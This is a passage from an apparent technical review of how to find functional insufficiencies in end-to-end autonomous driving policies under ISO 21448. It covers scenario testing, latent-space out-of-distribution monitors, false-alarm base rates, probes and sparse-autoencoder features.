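With v = 8.94 m/s, L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.67 m margin. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the steering change caused by the condition over the whole lap and divided it by this tolerance. The policy fails the check if the result is above 1 or below −1.

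On the motorway loop, the calculation matched the driving results in every case. The network trained only on clear weather passed in fog but failed at night and in low sun, while the other network passed in every case.

On the arterial road, the network trained only on clear weather had a calculated error at full strength of 0.69 in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed a check at the captured strengths alone. But the error peaked between those strengths, at 1.01 in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 in low sun (s = 0.60).

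In Ghalan and colleagues' driving tests, the same network left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun. An ordinary driving test at the captured strengths would therefore have caught the failure, which only the calculated check missed. These results don't quite support their conclusion that the failure had been between the test cases the whole time, and the peak at an intermediate strength can't explain why the car failed at full strength. The check more likely missed the failure because it averages over a lap, so a large error to the left on one bend can cancel a large error to the right on another, although either could take the car out of its lane.

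The fog result is also fragile. Ghalan and colleagues fitted the time of 1.85 seconds to the motorway laps and reused it on the arterial road. The ratio grows with the square of that time, so a value of 1.83 seconds would bring the fog ratio from 1.01 to below 1. The low-sun ratio of 1.87 has a much larger margin. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving the network at the intermediate strengths for future work. A 41% mixture of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like 41% fog, so the next step is to render light fog and drive the network through it.

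The network trained on all four conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night on the arterial road, and no single strength of either condition took its calculated error out of tolerance. But when the strength could change between each of 133 points and the next, the error reached 1.18 in fog and 1.21 in the opposite direction at night. Ten strengths at each point would give 10¹³³ combinations, too many to test by driving. Real fog is patchy, so some variation is realistic, but the calculation assumes that every patch pushes the steering the same way, which is very unlikely.

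For the definition, the lesson is that an engineer should compare each strength with the absence of the condition:

effect(s) = P(H | do(X = s)) − P(H | do(X = 0))

If this effect can peak anywhere in the range, checking only the two ends is not enough. Bound propagation can cover the whole range for small steering networks, and the largest one here had about 102,000 artificial neurons in its main layers. Policies such as UniAD and SimLingo are far larger, and the calculation requires more computation as network size increases.

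### How many runs a combination needs

Twenty factors that are either present or absent give 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. If an engineer tests each pair and triple at the usual 5% significance level, nine or ten pairs and 57 triples will look harmful by chance. The engineer has to confirm each apparent trigger on fresh runs.

Ruling out a trigger takes much longer. If the policy completes n independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The standard's test-distance calculation for emergency braking uses the same factor of three, with kilometres in place of runs. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure for each combination.

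Foster and colleagues' CARLA runs averaged about 13 minutes each. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take one machine nine months. Testing all 190 pairs separately would take about 141 years, and testing the triples would take more than 800.

Engineers can reduce the number of runs by counting each run towards many combinations. If a random half of the 20 factors is present in each run, any given pair is present in about a quarter of the runs. About 120,000 runs would then give every pair its 30,000, and 100 machines could finish them in 11 days. But the average run would contain ten unusual conditions, and some conditions hide others. Fog removes the glare of a low sun, for example. If each factor is present in only one run in ten, which is closer to real traffic, a pair appears in one run in 100, and engineers need 3 million runs.

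Strong triggers take far fewer runs to find. The combination of low sun and a pale lorry causes a collision in 4% of encounters, so 75 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one collision. Testing all 190 pairs this way would take 14,250 runs, which 100 machines could complete in little more than a day. Scenario tests are therefore a practical way to find combinations that often cause a failure, but they are poorly suited to proving that a combination almost never causes one.

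*WM-Cov* (2026) measures the share of categories, and of pairs of categories, that a set of simulated tests has visited. A pair counts as covered after one visit, so a test set can reach 100% coverage without ruling out a 50% failure rate for a given pair. Coverage is still useful for finding untested combinations. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved industry practitioners, found only one study on the completeness of end-to-end testing. The practitioners saw setting a coverage target as one of the remaining difficulties.

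### Does a simulated trigger exist on the road?

A simulator can fail to expose a real failure, or it can produce failures that don't happen on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, calls these false confidence and false alarms. It cites evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to physical vehicles and that different simulators can give different results for the same system. Of the studies reviewed, 94% report some form of validation or measurement, but only 61 use measures from more than one of four families: sensor and perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Convincing images alone don't show that a policy drives the same way in a simulator as on the road.

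Before settling on blended images, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 on the road area, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. The two kinds of fog looked similar but affected the policy differently, and real fog could affect it differently again.

Defenders of simulation can reply that a paired test needs less realism than an absolute one. If the simulated asphalt looks wrong, it looks wrong in both runs, and much of its influence cancels out. Gerstenecker and colleagues make the related argument that robustness in CARLA is a necessary step towards robustness on the road, though they don't claim that their results transfer directly.

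The reply works for factors that the simulator reproduces accurately, such as the presence of a car ahead. It is weaker for a low sun, because if the simulator draws glare badly, the error appears in only one run of each pair and does not cancel. Failing in CARLA also may not rule out success on the road, since a policy trained on real images might fail in the simulator only because the simulated images are unfamiliar.

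Engineers can check part of this by giving the policy a real recording and a reconstruction of the same scene, then comparing its plans. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) ran this kind of check open-loop on three end-to-end policies and found very similar prediction errors between the two. That supports using reconstructed images along the recorded path, but the images may be worse once the car leaves it. A test track is a better check for a few serious candidates. For example, engineers can park a pale lorry there on a sunny evening, then repeat the approach with a dark one.

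### Factors nobody thought to vary

An engineer can change only the factors in the scenario description. If the simulator picks the colour of each lorry at random and doesn't record it, the engineers in the example will find that a low sun raises the collision rate, but not why it does so only in some scenes. They might then restrict the function at sunrise and sunset, which is safe but excludes far more driving than necessary.

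Sometimes the missing factor is the car itself. Foster and colleagues ran two learned policies on the same CARLA scenarios in two cars, the Lincoln saloon the policies were trained in and a tiny BMW Isetta. In the Isetta, the average penalty factor, which is 1 for a run without a violation, fell by 0.11 for both policies. It barely changed for two control programs with access to the simulator's internal data. No one would have arrived at this test from a list of weather and traffic conditions. It is unclear whether the car's model counts as a scenario condition under ISO 21448, so a developer would do better to name the permitted car models in the specification.

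One remedy is to examine the failures directly. Engineers who watched the 18 collisions in the invented example would probably notice the lorries even without a parameter for them, much as Adee and colleagues' experts found traffic density by examining scenes that their model explained badly. Another is to draw scenarios from recorded traffic, which contains details that nobody listed. The one study on completeness in *From Research to Practice* does this by collecting real examples of a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and learning which parameter values occur together. People still choose the parameters, however, and both remedies work only if the unlisted factor appears in the data. For conditions that have not appeared, the developer needs a separate estimate of the residual risk from unknown scenarios.

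## Defining insufficiency by the policy's internal representation

Scenario tests can only vary factors that someone thought to include. But anything in the sensor data that affects an end-to-end policy's plan must also affect the policy's internal activations, even if no test includes it. Some researchers therefore look for insufficiencies in those activations.

The proposal defines insufficiency in two ways. First, an insufficiency is a region of latent space in which the policy drives unsafely. Latent space is the set of all values the latent representation can take, so a layer with 512 activations has a 512-dimensional latent space. Second, a policy is insufficient if it encodes two road situations almost identically even though they require different actions.

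### Unsafe regions and scenes encoded alike

Let z = f(x) be the activations at a chosen layer for sensor data x, and let g(z) be the plan that the rest of the network computes from them. A region L of latent space is insufficient if

P(H | z ∈ L) > p₀,

where H is again hazardous behaviour and p₀ its highest acceptable probability. This is the scenario-based definition with a different kind of region, so the engineer still needs a behaviour specification to decide what counts as H.

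The second part can reveal a problem before the car has done anything wrong. Suppose that no information bypasses the chosen layer. If two scenes produce identical activations, g gives both the same plan, and if they demand different plans, at least one is wrong. Nearly identical activations leave a little room. If the plan changes by at most K per unit of distance in latent space and the activations are δ apart, the plans differ by at most Kδ. If the correct plans differ by Δ, at least one of the network's plans is wrong by at least

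(Δ − Kδ) / 2.

For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat requires braking at 6 m/s², and a shadow of the same shape requires none. If the network's plans for the two can differ by only 1 m/s², it can do no better than brake at 3.5 m/s² for the pedestrian and 2.5 m/s² for the shadow. For a large network, a guaranteed value of K is hard to calculate and usually far too high to be useful, so close activations are a reason to test a pair of scenes but don't prove that the policy handles either one badly.

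Similar encodings of two scenes are harmless if both scenes require the same action. For example, a policy can treat a white van and a pale lorry at the same distance alike, and a good planner should probably discard some of the difference between them.

Comparing encodings can also help with diagnosis. For example, the policy that stops only behind other cars ignores traffic lights. An engineer can expose this without access to activations by comparing its plans for an empty junction with a red light and with a green one. But the activations may show where in the network the difference disappears. If an early layer separates the red scenes from the green ones and a late layer doesn't, the camera captured the colour and the network later discarded it. The engineer should then examine the training examples and the loss function before buying a better camera. Engineers can find out what a layer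 contains by using probes, which are small models trained to read a given property from the activations.

### Measuring how unusual an activation is

Engineers rarely know in advance which regions are unsafe, so most methods look for activations or inputs unlike those in training, on the assumption that the policy drives worse there. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

The simplest measure is distance from the training activations. The Mahalanobis distance is

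d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the training activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and which ones vary together. The formula scales each deviation by the usual spread. If one activation has a standard deviation of 2 in training and an unrelated one has 0.1, a shift of 1 counts as half a unit in the first and 10 units in the second. An alternative is the average distance to the k nearest training examples.

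A single mean works badly if the training data form separate groups, such as day and night driving, because the midpoint between them counts as the most familiar place even if no training example lies near it. A density model can represent several groups. In a Gaussian mixture, the score is

s(z) = −log Σⱼ wⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where each group j has a weight wⱼ and a bell-shaped distribution N with its own mean and covariance. The score is high where training examples are rare.

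Reconstruction error requires a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild it. Trained on ordinary driving, it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an image x with width W, height H and C colour channels, and its reconstruction x′, the error is the mean squared difference between their pixel values:

e(x) = (1 / WHC) Σ (x − x′)².

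Ensemble disagreement requires several policies, which engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. If N policies propose steering angles a₁ to a_N with mean ā, the disagreement is their variance:

s² = (1/N) Σₙ (aₙ − ā)².

Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative to an ensemble that takes less compute. It runs one network several times, each time with a different random selection of neurons switched off. Both methods miss errors that all the policies learned from the same data, because the outputs will be similar and the variance will be low.

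Clustering starts from known failures and looks for groups among them. The common k-means method chooses groups Cⱼ with centres mⱼ to minimise

Σⱼ Σ ‖z − mⱼ‖², with the inner sum over the failures z in group Cⱼ.

The engineer has to choose the number of groups, and the groups found in a small set of failures can be misleading. A flat boundary can almost always divide eighteen points in 512 dimensions into any two groups, so a clean separation is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful.

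Little research seems to cluster an end-to-end driving policy's failures by the policy's activations. In related work, *DRARL* (2025) sorts disengagements, in which an automated car stops driving itself, into unusual and ordinary ones, but it uses the movements of vehicles rather than the policy's activations. A generative model summarises past driving and predicts many possible next states of the traffic. If the actual next state is improbable under those predictions, the method labels it out-of-distribution.

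### SelfOracle and its successors

The earliest experiments used small steering networks in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a tool that passes camera images through an autoencoder and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

The tool fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving and derives the threshold from it. In one example, the fitted curve has a mean error of 0.038. If the developer accepts false alarms in 1% of normal cases, the threshold is about 0.065.

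Stocco and colleagues trained three networks on sunny driving and ran 72 simulations on three tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and checked whether SelfOracle raised an alarm in windows at least four seconds before a crash or a departure from the road. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, SelfOracle's best autoencoder raised an alarm in 405 of the 526 windows (77%). A rival method based on distance between image features detected 33%.

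However, only 28% of the alarms in these conditions were correct. The false-alarm rate was 4.6% in sunshine, close to the target, but 11.9% in the altered conditions, where the car often drove safely through weather that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Predictions up to six seconds ahead were almost as good. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because their simulations always contained a good deal of unusual weather, so the alarm may have been responding to the rain rather than the approaching crash.

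SelfOracle does not examine the driving network, so it would give a scene the same score however well the network drove. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) uses 265 failures to compare SelfOracle with methods that use a driving network's internals. One of these, ThirdEye, uses attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image influenced the output. The table gives the percentage of failures each method predicted, followed by the percentage of its alarms that were correct, averaged over windows one to three seconds before the failure.

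| Method | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Defective network in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 42 | 92 / 96 | 95 / 100 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 |

The last column shows results for networks with deliberately introduced defects. These networks drove in the familiar sunny conditions and sometimes left the road. SelfOracle did much worse here than in extreme weather, as one would expect of a method that only checks for unfamiliar images.

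The ensembles' success is harder to interpret. Grewal and colleagues built them from newly trained, reliable networks and had them score images from earlier simulations in which other networks drove. The ensembles' disagreement therefore didn't measure the defective network's uncertainty. It may have risen because the car was already drifting towards the edge of the road, where the camera's view is unusual. Grewal and colleagues also reported each method at its best threshold, which a developer would have to choose without knowing the results.

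The steering networks occupy about 4.7 MB each, and an ensemble of 50 needed only 17.7 milliseconds per image. Running even five copies of a large end-to-end policy in a car would take much more memory and computation.

### Tests on end-to-end planners

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) casts doubt on whether unusual activations predict failure in larger policies. The study examined VAD, a modular end-to-end policy, on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. It counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this standard, 31% of 5,119 frames were failures.

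Gaussian mixtures fitted to VAD's image features and bird's-eye-view features, which represent the scene from above, were used to score how unusual the activations were. The scores were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5. The image features reached 0.500 and the bird's-eye-view features 0.526, which made the scores practically useless for predicting failures.

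This result has limited generality. Advani and colleagues averaged each feature over the whole image or map, so a small child at the roadside would hardly change the score. For LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps, they kept some information about position, and the density score reached 0.729. They don't report a density score for VAD's planning representation, the 512 activations closest to the trajectory.

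For that representation they tried something else. They trained a small classifier on examples labelled as failures or successes, which amounts to learning the unsafe regions directly. It worked much better. But a classifier that received only the car's own state, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned trajectory did better still, and adding the activations didn't improve it:

| Type of failure | Activations only | State, command and trajectory | Both |
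|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Contact with the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The edge-of-road result deserves the most weight. Deviating from the human's path may be harmless, and a classifier that sees the trajectory has an obvious advantage in predicting that deviation. The simpler classifier was not given the position of the road's edge but still did at least as well.

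VAD computes its trajectory largely from the planning representation, so the activations should contain nearly all the information in the trajectory. The audit, however, measures how much a small classifier could extract from the available examples. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that a better classifier might extract more. For now, a developer who claims that a monitor needs access to the activations should have to show that such a monitor outperforms one without access.

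The results also show that a region that seems identifiable only from the activations can turn out to be an ordinary driving condition. For errors in the car's heading, the activations scored 0.910, but the driving command alone scored 0.795. VAD makes most of these errors when turning, and no classifier did much better than chance among sharply curved paths, so the activations had mostly indicated that the car was turning.

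*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results, including some in closed loop. Its RiskMonitor learns from past plans to predict whether a new one will cause a collision. One version uses only the planner's tokens, which are vectors that represent the other road users and the car's own plan. Another also compares the predicted paths of other road users with that plan.

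In the NeuroNCAP simulator, UniAD collided in 63.9% of the dangerous scenarios. Braking to a standstill whenever RiskMonitor raised an alarm cut the rate to 26.5% when the monitor used only the tokens, and to 23.7% when it also used the predicted paths. The activations carried enough information to prevent many crashes. However, the scenarios are designed to produce collisions, so a car that brakes readily will do well in them. The method also needs a token for each road user, which a monolithic policy may not provide.

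The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of layer. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of networks that predict the movements of traffic, compares two scores for detecting unfamiliar data. The network's loss gave an AUROC of 0.510, while the loss's gradient, which indicates how strongly an example would change the network's weights, gave 0.709. The study also applied gradient scores to simple driving policies in a simulator. The scores worked very well for merging, where normal driving and collisions already looked distinctly different.

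There is less evidence for vision-language-action models. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), developers keep the language component partly to deal with rare situations, for which it has the least suitable training data. Methods for detecting unfamiliar input while driving exist, but current evaluations of these models omit them. In robotics, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's internal action embeddings contain signs of failure that the robot's movements and camera images don't show. VAD's results are a good reason to test that hypothesis against a simple baseline before relying on it in a car.

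### Is an unusual activation an insufficiency?

ISO 21448 defines a functional insufficiency by its contribution to hazardous behaviour, not by distance from the training data. An activation unlike any produced by the training data is therefore at most evidence of a *potential* functional insufficiency until someone shows that it contributes to hazardous behaviour.

An unusual activation is not by itself an output insufficiency, even if the first half of the network is treated as a separate element whose output is its activations. An output is inadequate only relative to a requirement, and nobody has written one for 512 activations that have no assigned meaning. The most plausible requirement is that the first half must produce distinguishable activations for scenes that require different actions. That requirement still depends on actions, and ISO's definition would still require a link to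 hazardous behaviour.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a similar distinction for neural networks in general. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is here the model's final answer and Ω(x) the right one. This set overlaps with the set of familiar inputs, but the two differ in both directions. A driving policy has no single right answer, so "handled safely" has to replace "handled correctly".

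A policy can fail in a familiar scene. When the policy that ignores traffic lights reaches a red light in clear weather with no car ahead, it drives through. Its activations look normal because its training data contained thousands of such junctions. Distance, density and reconstruction error all miss the failure, and an ensemble may miss it too if every member learned to follow the car ahead. The first part of the latent definition classifies the region as insufficient, but only because the behaviour specification forbids running red lights. The second part does better because it can detect that red and green scenes have nearly the same encoding.

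When a motorway policy first encounters a lorry carrying a wind turbine blade, its activations may be far from anything in training, yet the car may still keep a generous distance and pass safely. Under a definition based on unfamiliarity, this would be an insufficiency, but under ISO's it would not. A developer who restricted the function whenever activations looked like this would lose some safe driving for no benefit. SelfOracle's extra false alarms in bad weather are the same error on a larger scale.

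The mismatch also appears when developers compare whole sets of recordings. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes a classifier trained to tell road-test data from different weeks apart by their latent representations. It was right 53.4% of the time, a small but detectable difference from guessing. According to the paper, such a shift need not change every performance measure equally. A developer who finds that this month's activations differ from last month's still has to check whether the car drives any worse.

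### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector of real hazards will raise mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that 1 segment of driving in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a detector flags 95% of hazardous segments and 2% of the rest. Out of a million segments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not hazardous | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
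| Total | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of 20,093 alarms are right, or about 0.5%. If each segment lasts 10 seconds, the car meets a hazard about once every 28 hours of driving, and the detector raises a false alarm about every 8 minutes. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless segments.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common hazards are. The detector in the example would score at least 0.93. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for rare cases, since precision is the share of alarms that are correct. SelfOracle's best autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.924 but a precision-recall area of 0.320, even though crashes were far more common in its simulations than on real roads.

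The same effect explains part of RiskMonitor's success. In NeuroNCAP, at a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 95.0% of its alarms were correct, but 50.4% of the samples were collisions. These figures imply that it flagged about 2.7% of the harmless samples. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same on a road where 1 segment in 10,000 is hazardous, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. On nuScenes, which is closer to ordinary driving, the corresponding precision was between 46.5% and 63.1% across the four planners tested.

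The harm false alarms do depends on how the alarm is used. If it makes a car brake hard without cause every 8 minutes, the braking is itself dangerous. False alarms matter less when the alarm is used to choose recordings for an engineer to examine. In the example, a flagged segment is 47 times as likely to be hazardous as one chosen at random, which saves the engineer a great deal of work even though 199 of every 200 flagged segments are not hazardous.

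*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a modular car. When the monitor detects an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to a simpler perception system that doesn't use AI and saves the data for later development. A monolithic policy has no perception module to replace, so its developer would need an entire backup driving system.

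### Thresholds, retraining and names

A threshold on an activation score has no physical meaning. Engineers can argue about whether a following distance of 60 metres is safe because they know how quickly cars brake, but they have no similar basis for judging a reconstruction error of 0.065. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the representation, where a failure appears as a statistical deviation and not as a distinct state.

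Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened its test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4. No brightness level separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. SelfOracle's gamma curve does give a principled threshold, but the threshold controls the rate of false alarms in normal driving and does not measure the risk above it.

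The best reply is to set the threshold by the policy's behaviour. The engineer runs the policy in closed loop, records the scores and finds the level above which hazardous behaviour becomes more probable than p₀. The threshold then corresponds to a probability of hazardous behaviour, but only for driving similar to the test runs. In other weather, the probability at the same score may be quite different, as with the false alarms in SelfOracle's experiments.

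Retraining causes a separate difficulty because it moves the regions, so a region recorded for one software release can't simply be carried over to the next. The regions can move even if the driving stays exactly the same. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, exchanges two coordinates of latent space but leaves every output unchanged. Normally the driving changes too, and Guérin and colleagues note that the ideal monitor depends on the particular network, since different weights produce different errors.

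To deal with this, developers can store the recordings that defined the region instead of its coordinates, then feed them to the new network and see where the activations fall. If the scenes no longer lie together, the old region may have no counterpart in the new network. Developers then have to check by driving whether the hazard is also gone, because the same scenes could still be dangerous for several different reasons.

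The conditions found this way have no names, which is the most serious limit for identifying triggering conditions under clause 7. A condition such as "activation 212 above 3.1 and activation 407 below −0.8" is useless in an operational design domain because a driver can't check it before switching the function on. A test engineer also can't recreate it directly on a track.

One answer is to describe the region in words. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, reports that Greer and Trivedi used language-augmented latent representations to monitor autonomous cars. Models of this general type place images and sentences in a shared space, so an engineer can search for the sentence that best matches a group of scenes. This space may differ from the driving policy's internal representation, and the best sentence may describe something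 the policy does not use.

In the invented example of the motorway policy that collided 18 times while driving towards a low sun, engineers could group the policy's activations from just before each collision and find that 16 of the 18 are close together. A language model might describe those scenes as "sunset on a motorway", which is accurate but omits the pale lorries. Any such description is only a candidate triggering condition until the engineers test it by changing the scene.

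If the collisions stop, the engineers can write down the triggering condition and no longer need the coordinates that led them to it. If no description passes such tests, they could still program the car to hand over to the driver whenever the policy's activations enter the region. ISO 21448 allows handover as a way to reduce risk, but the developer would have to show that the request comes early enough for the driver to react and that drivers don't learn to ignore it.

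## Auxiliary outputs, probes and stated reasons as substitutes for a perception output

Engineers could identify triggering conditions more easily if the policy produced an output they could read and compare with the road, as they do with a conventional object list. Four things might replace that list: the interfaces inside a modular end-to-end policy, auxiliary outputs trained alongside the trajectory, probes fitted to the finished network, and the reasons a vision-language-action model generates before it acts. Any of these can correctly indicate a pedestrian, but this helps explain the car's behaviour only if the trajectory depends on that information.

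### The dependence condition

Suppose the last part of the policy computes the trajectory as g(s, r), where s is the information that the substitute reports and r is everything else that reaches this part. To test for dependence, an engineer changes s to s′, keeps r fixed and measures

D(g(s′, r), g(s, r)),

where D is the distance between the two trajectories. If s is the colour of a traffic light, the engineer changes "red" to "green" at an empty junction, where nothing else calls for a stop. If the car still stops, r was enough to stop it, and the reported colour does not explain the stop.

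The test needs a control, because a network may react to any unfamiliar change in its inputs. The engineer should also make a change of similar size that preserves the meaning, and subtract its effect from the test result. They then have to compare the difference with a limit, such as the tolerance in the behaviour specification.

### Interfaces inside a modular policy

UniAD's detection and tracking module outputs one vector for each tracked object. Later modules use this vector directly, while a small decoder turns it into a box that a person can read. An engineer can compare the boxes with labelled objects and look for conditions in which misses are common, much as Adee and colleagues did for lidar.

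The engineer can also inject errors by deleting a pedestrian's vector for two seconds, which is close to removing the pedestrian from a conventional object list. However, UniAD's planner also receives a bird's-eye-view representation of the scene. If the car keeps braking after the deletion, the planner probably detected the pedestrian from that representation, so the boxes are an incomplete record of what the planner used. Few published studies seem to measure how much such deletions change a planner's trajectory.

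In some planners, the trajectory must depend on an intermediate output. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examines GTRS, which predicts separate scores for each candidate trajectory, including one for collisions and one for traffic lights, and uses them to choose a trajectory. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) lists interpretable cost maps among the safety innovations for end-to-end systems. These maps can work in a similar way if the planner chooses the path with the lowest cost.

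Such scores describe the expected quality of a trajectory and may contain little information about what the policy perceived. In GTRS, the traffic-light score is at its maximum when the scene contains no traffic light. If the policy missed a red light, the score would therefore be the same as on a road without lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models should score violations instead, so that a high value indicates that the network has detected something.

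### Auxiliary outputs and the car's own motion

To produce an auxiliary output, developers attach a small extra branch to a layer that the planner also uses. They train both together, typically by minimising

L = L_trajectory + λ·L_detection,

where λ sets the weight given to detection. The training pushes the shared layer to encode pedestrians, which may improve the driving. But if the planner doesn't receive the branch's output, developers can remove the branch from the finished car without changing any trajectory.

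Deleting the auxiliary output therefore doesn't test whether the planner depends on the information in it. To test that, the engineer has to alter the shared activations from which the branch computes the output. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that such outputs indicate what the network's representation contains but don't identify the features the planner uses.

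If the branch misses a pedestrian, its output is inadequate, but that output can't contribute to hazardous behaviour because no later element receives it. An engineer applying ISO 21448 can therefore treat the miss as, at most, a sign that the shared activations may also be inadequate for planning.

Motzkus and Bernhard found a clear case of unused information in a planner called iPad. Removing the rear camera's images did not change the activations they examined, and they found no measurable gradient from the prediction to that camera. Even if a detector trained on the rear images had reported every approaching car perfectly, its detections would not have explained the trajectory. The finding suggests that a fast car approaching from behind during a lane change is a potential triggering condition.

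Concern that end-to-end driving policies may not use their perception goes back at least to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023). The paper discusses Ego-MLP, a small network that plans from the car's own motion without any perception. In the open-loop tests of the time, Ego-MLP performed about as well as UniAD and VAD, which both detect objects and map elements.

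This result means that good detection and open-loop planning scores, even together, are no evidence that the planner uses what the policy detects. It doesn't prove that UniAD ignored its detections, since two planners can reach the same score in different ways.

### Probes

An engineer can train a probe without changing the policy. The engineer freezes the network, runs it on labelled scenes and records the activations z at one layer. A simple probe for pedestrians then estimates

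p = σ(w·z + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The engineer tests the probe on new drives. Motzkus and Bernhard keep entire drives out of the training set, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a probe could do well by recognising the drive.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information it was trained to predict, but the planner may not use that information. Suppose a layer has two activations: z₁ is 1 when a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise, and z₂ measures how quickly the car is closing on the vehicle in front. If the planner sets the braking command to 2·z₂, a probe that reads z₁ will always report correctly whether a pedestrian is ahead, but the car will never brake for one.

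A poor result can also mislead, because the network may encode the pedestrian in a way that a simple probe can't decode. Conversely, a more complex probe may succeed by detecting the pedestrian itself, from image detail that the policy never used for that purpose. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network is a useful check, since a similar result there would show that the detection came mostly from the probe.

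### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It approximates the activations z as D·c, where each column of D is a direction in latent space and each entry of c gives the strength of one feature. Training minimises

‖z − D·c‖²

while allowing only a few entries of c to be non-zero at a time. The engineer then tries to name each feature by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest.

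Motzkus and Bernhard chose a 256-feature autoencoder for GTRS, with at most 64 features active at once. It reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations. But the planner's score on the extended NAVSIM benchmark fell from 0.524 to about 0.497 when it ran on the reproduced activations, so the variance that the autoencoder lost evidently had some effect on the driving.

A feature's activation shows that it is present, while its attribution estimates how much it contributed to a given trajectory's score. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active although the planner chose to go straight. Its attribution was negative because the feature lowered the score for going straight.

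The most useful result for a SOTIF analysis is that a group of features that respond to a car ahead influenced the traffic-light score as well as the collision scores. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often means there is a junction or a light. This resembles the shortcut of the policy that stops at red lights only behind another car. The result gives the engineer a potential triggering condition in plain words, a red light with no car ahead, and a reason to test it. It does not show that GTRS runs red lights, and the planner almost never did so on NAVSIM, where its traffic-light compliance was 0.9987.

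Deleting features directly tests whether a model depends on them. Motzkus and Bernhard set three features to zero. They chose one because it negatively influenced several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it.

| Measure | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
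| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The trajectories clearly depended on these three features, and the overall score rose above that of the original planner, partly because the driving was more cautious. Motzkus and Bernhard do not name the features, so the experiment does not show that people can interpret them.

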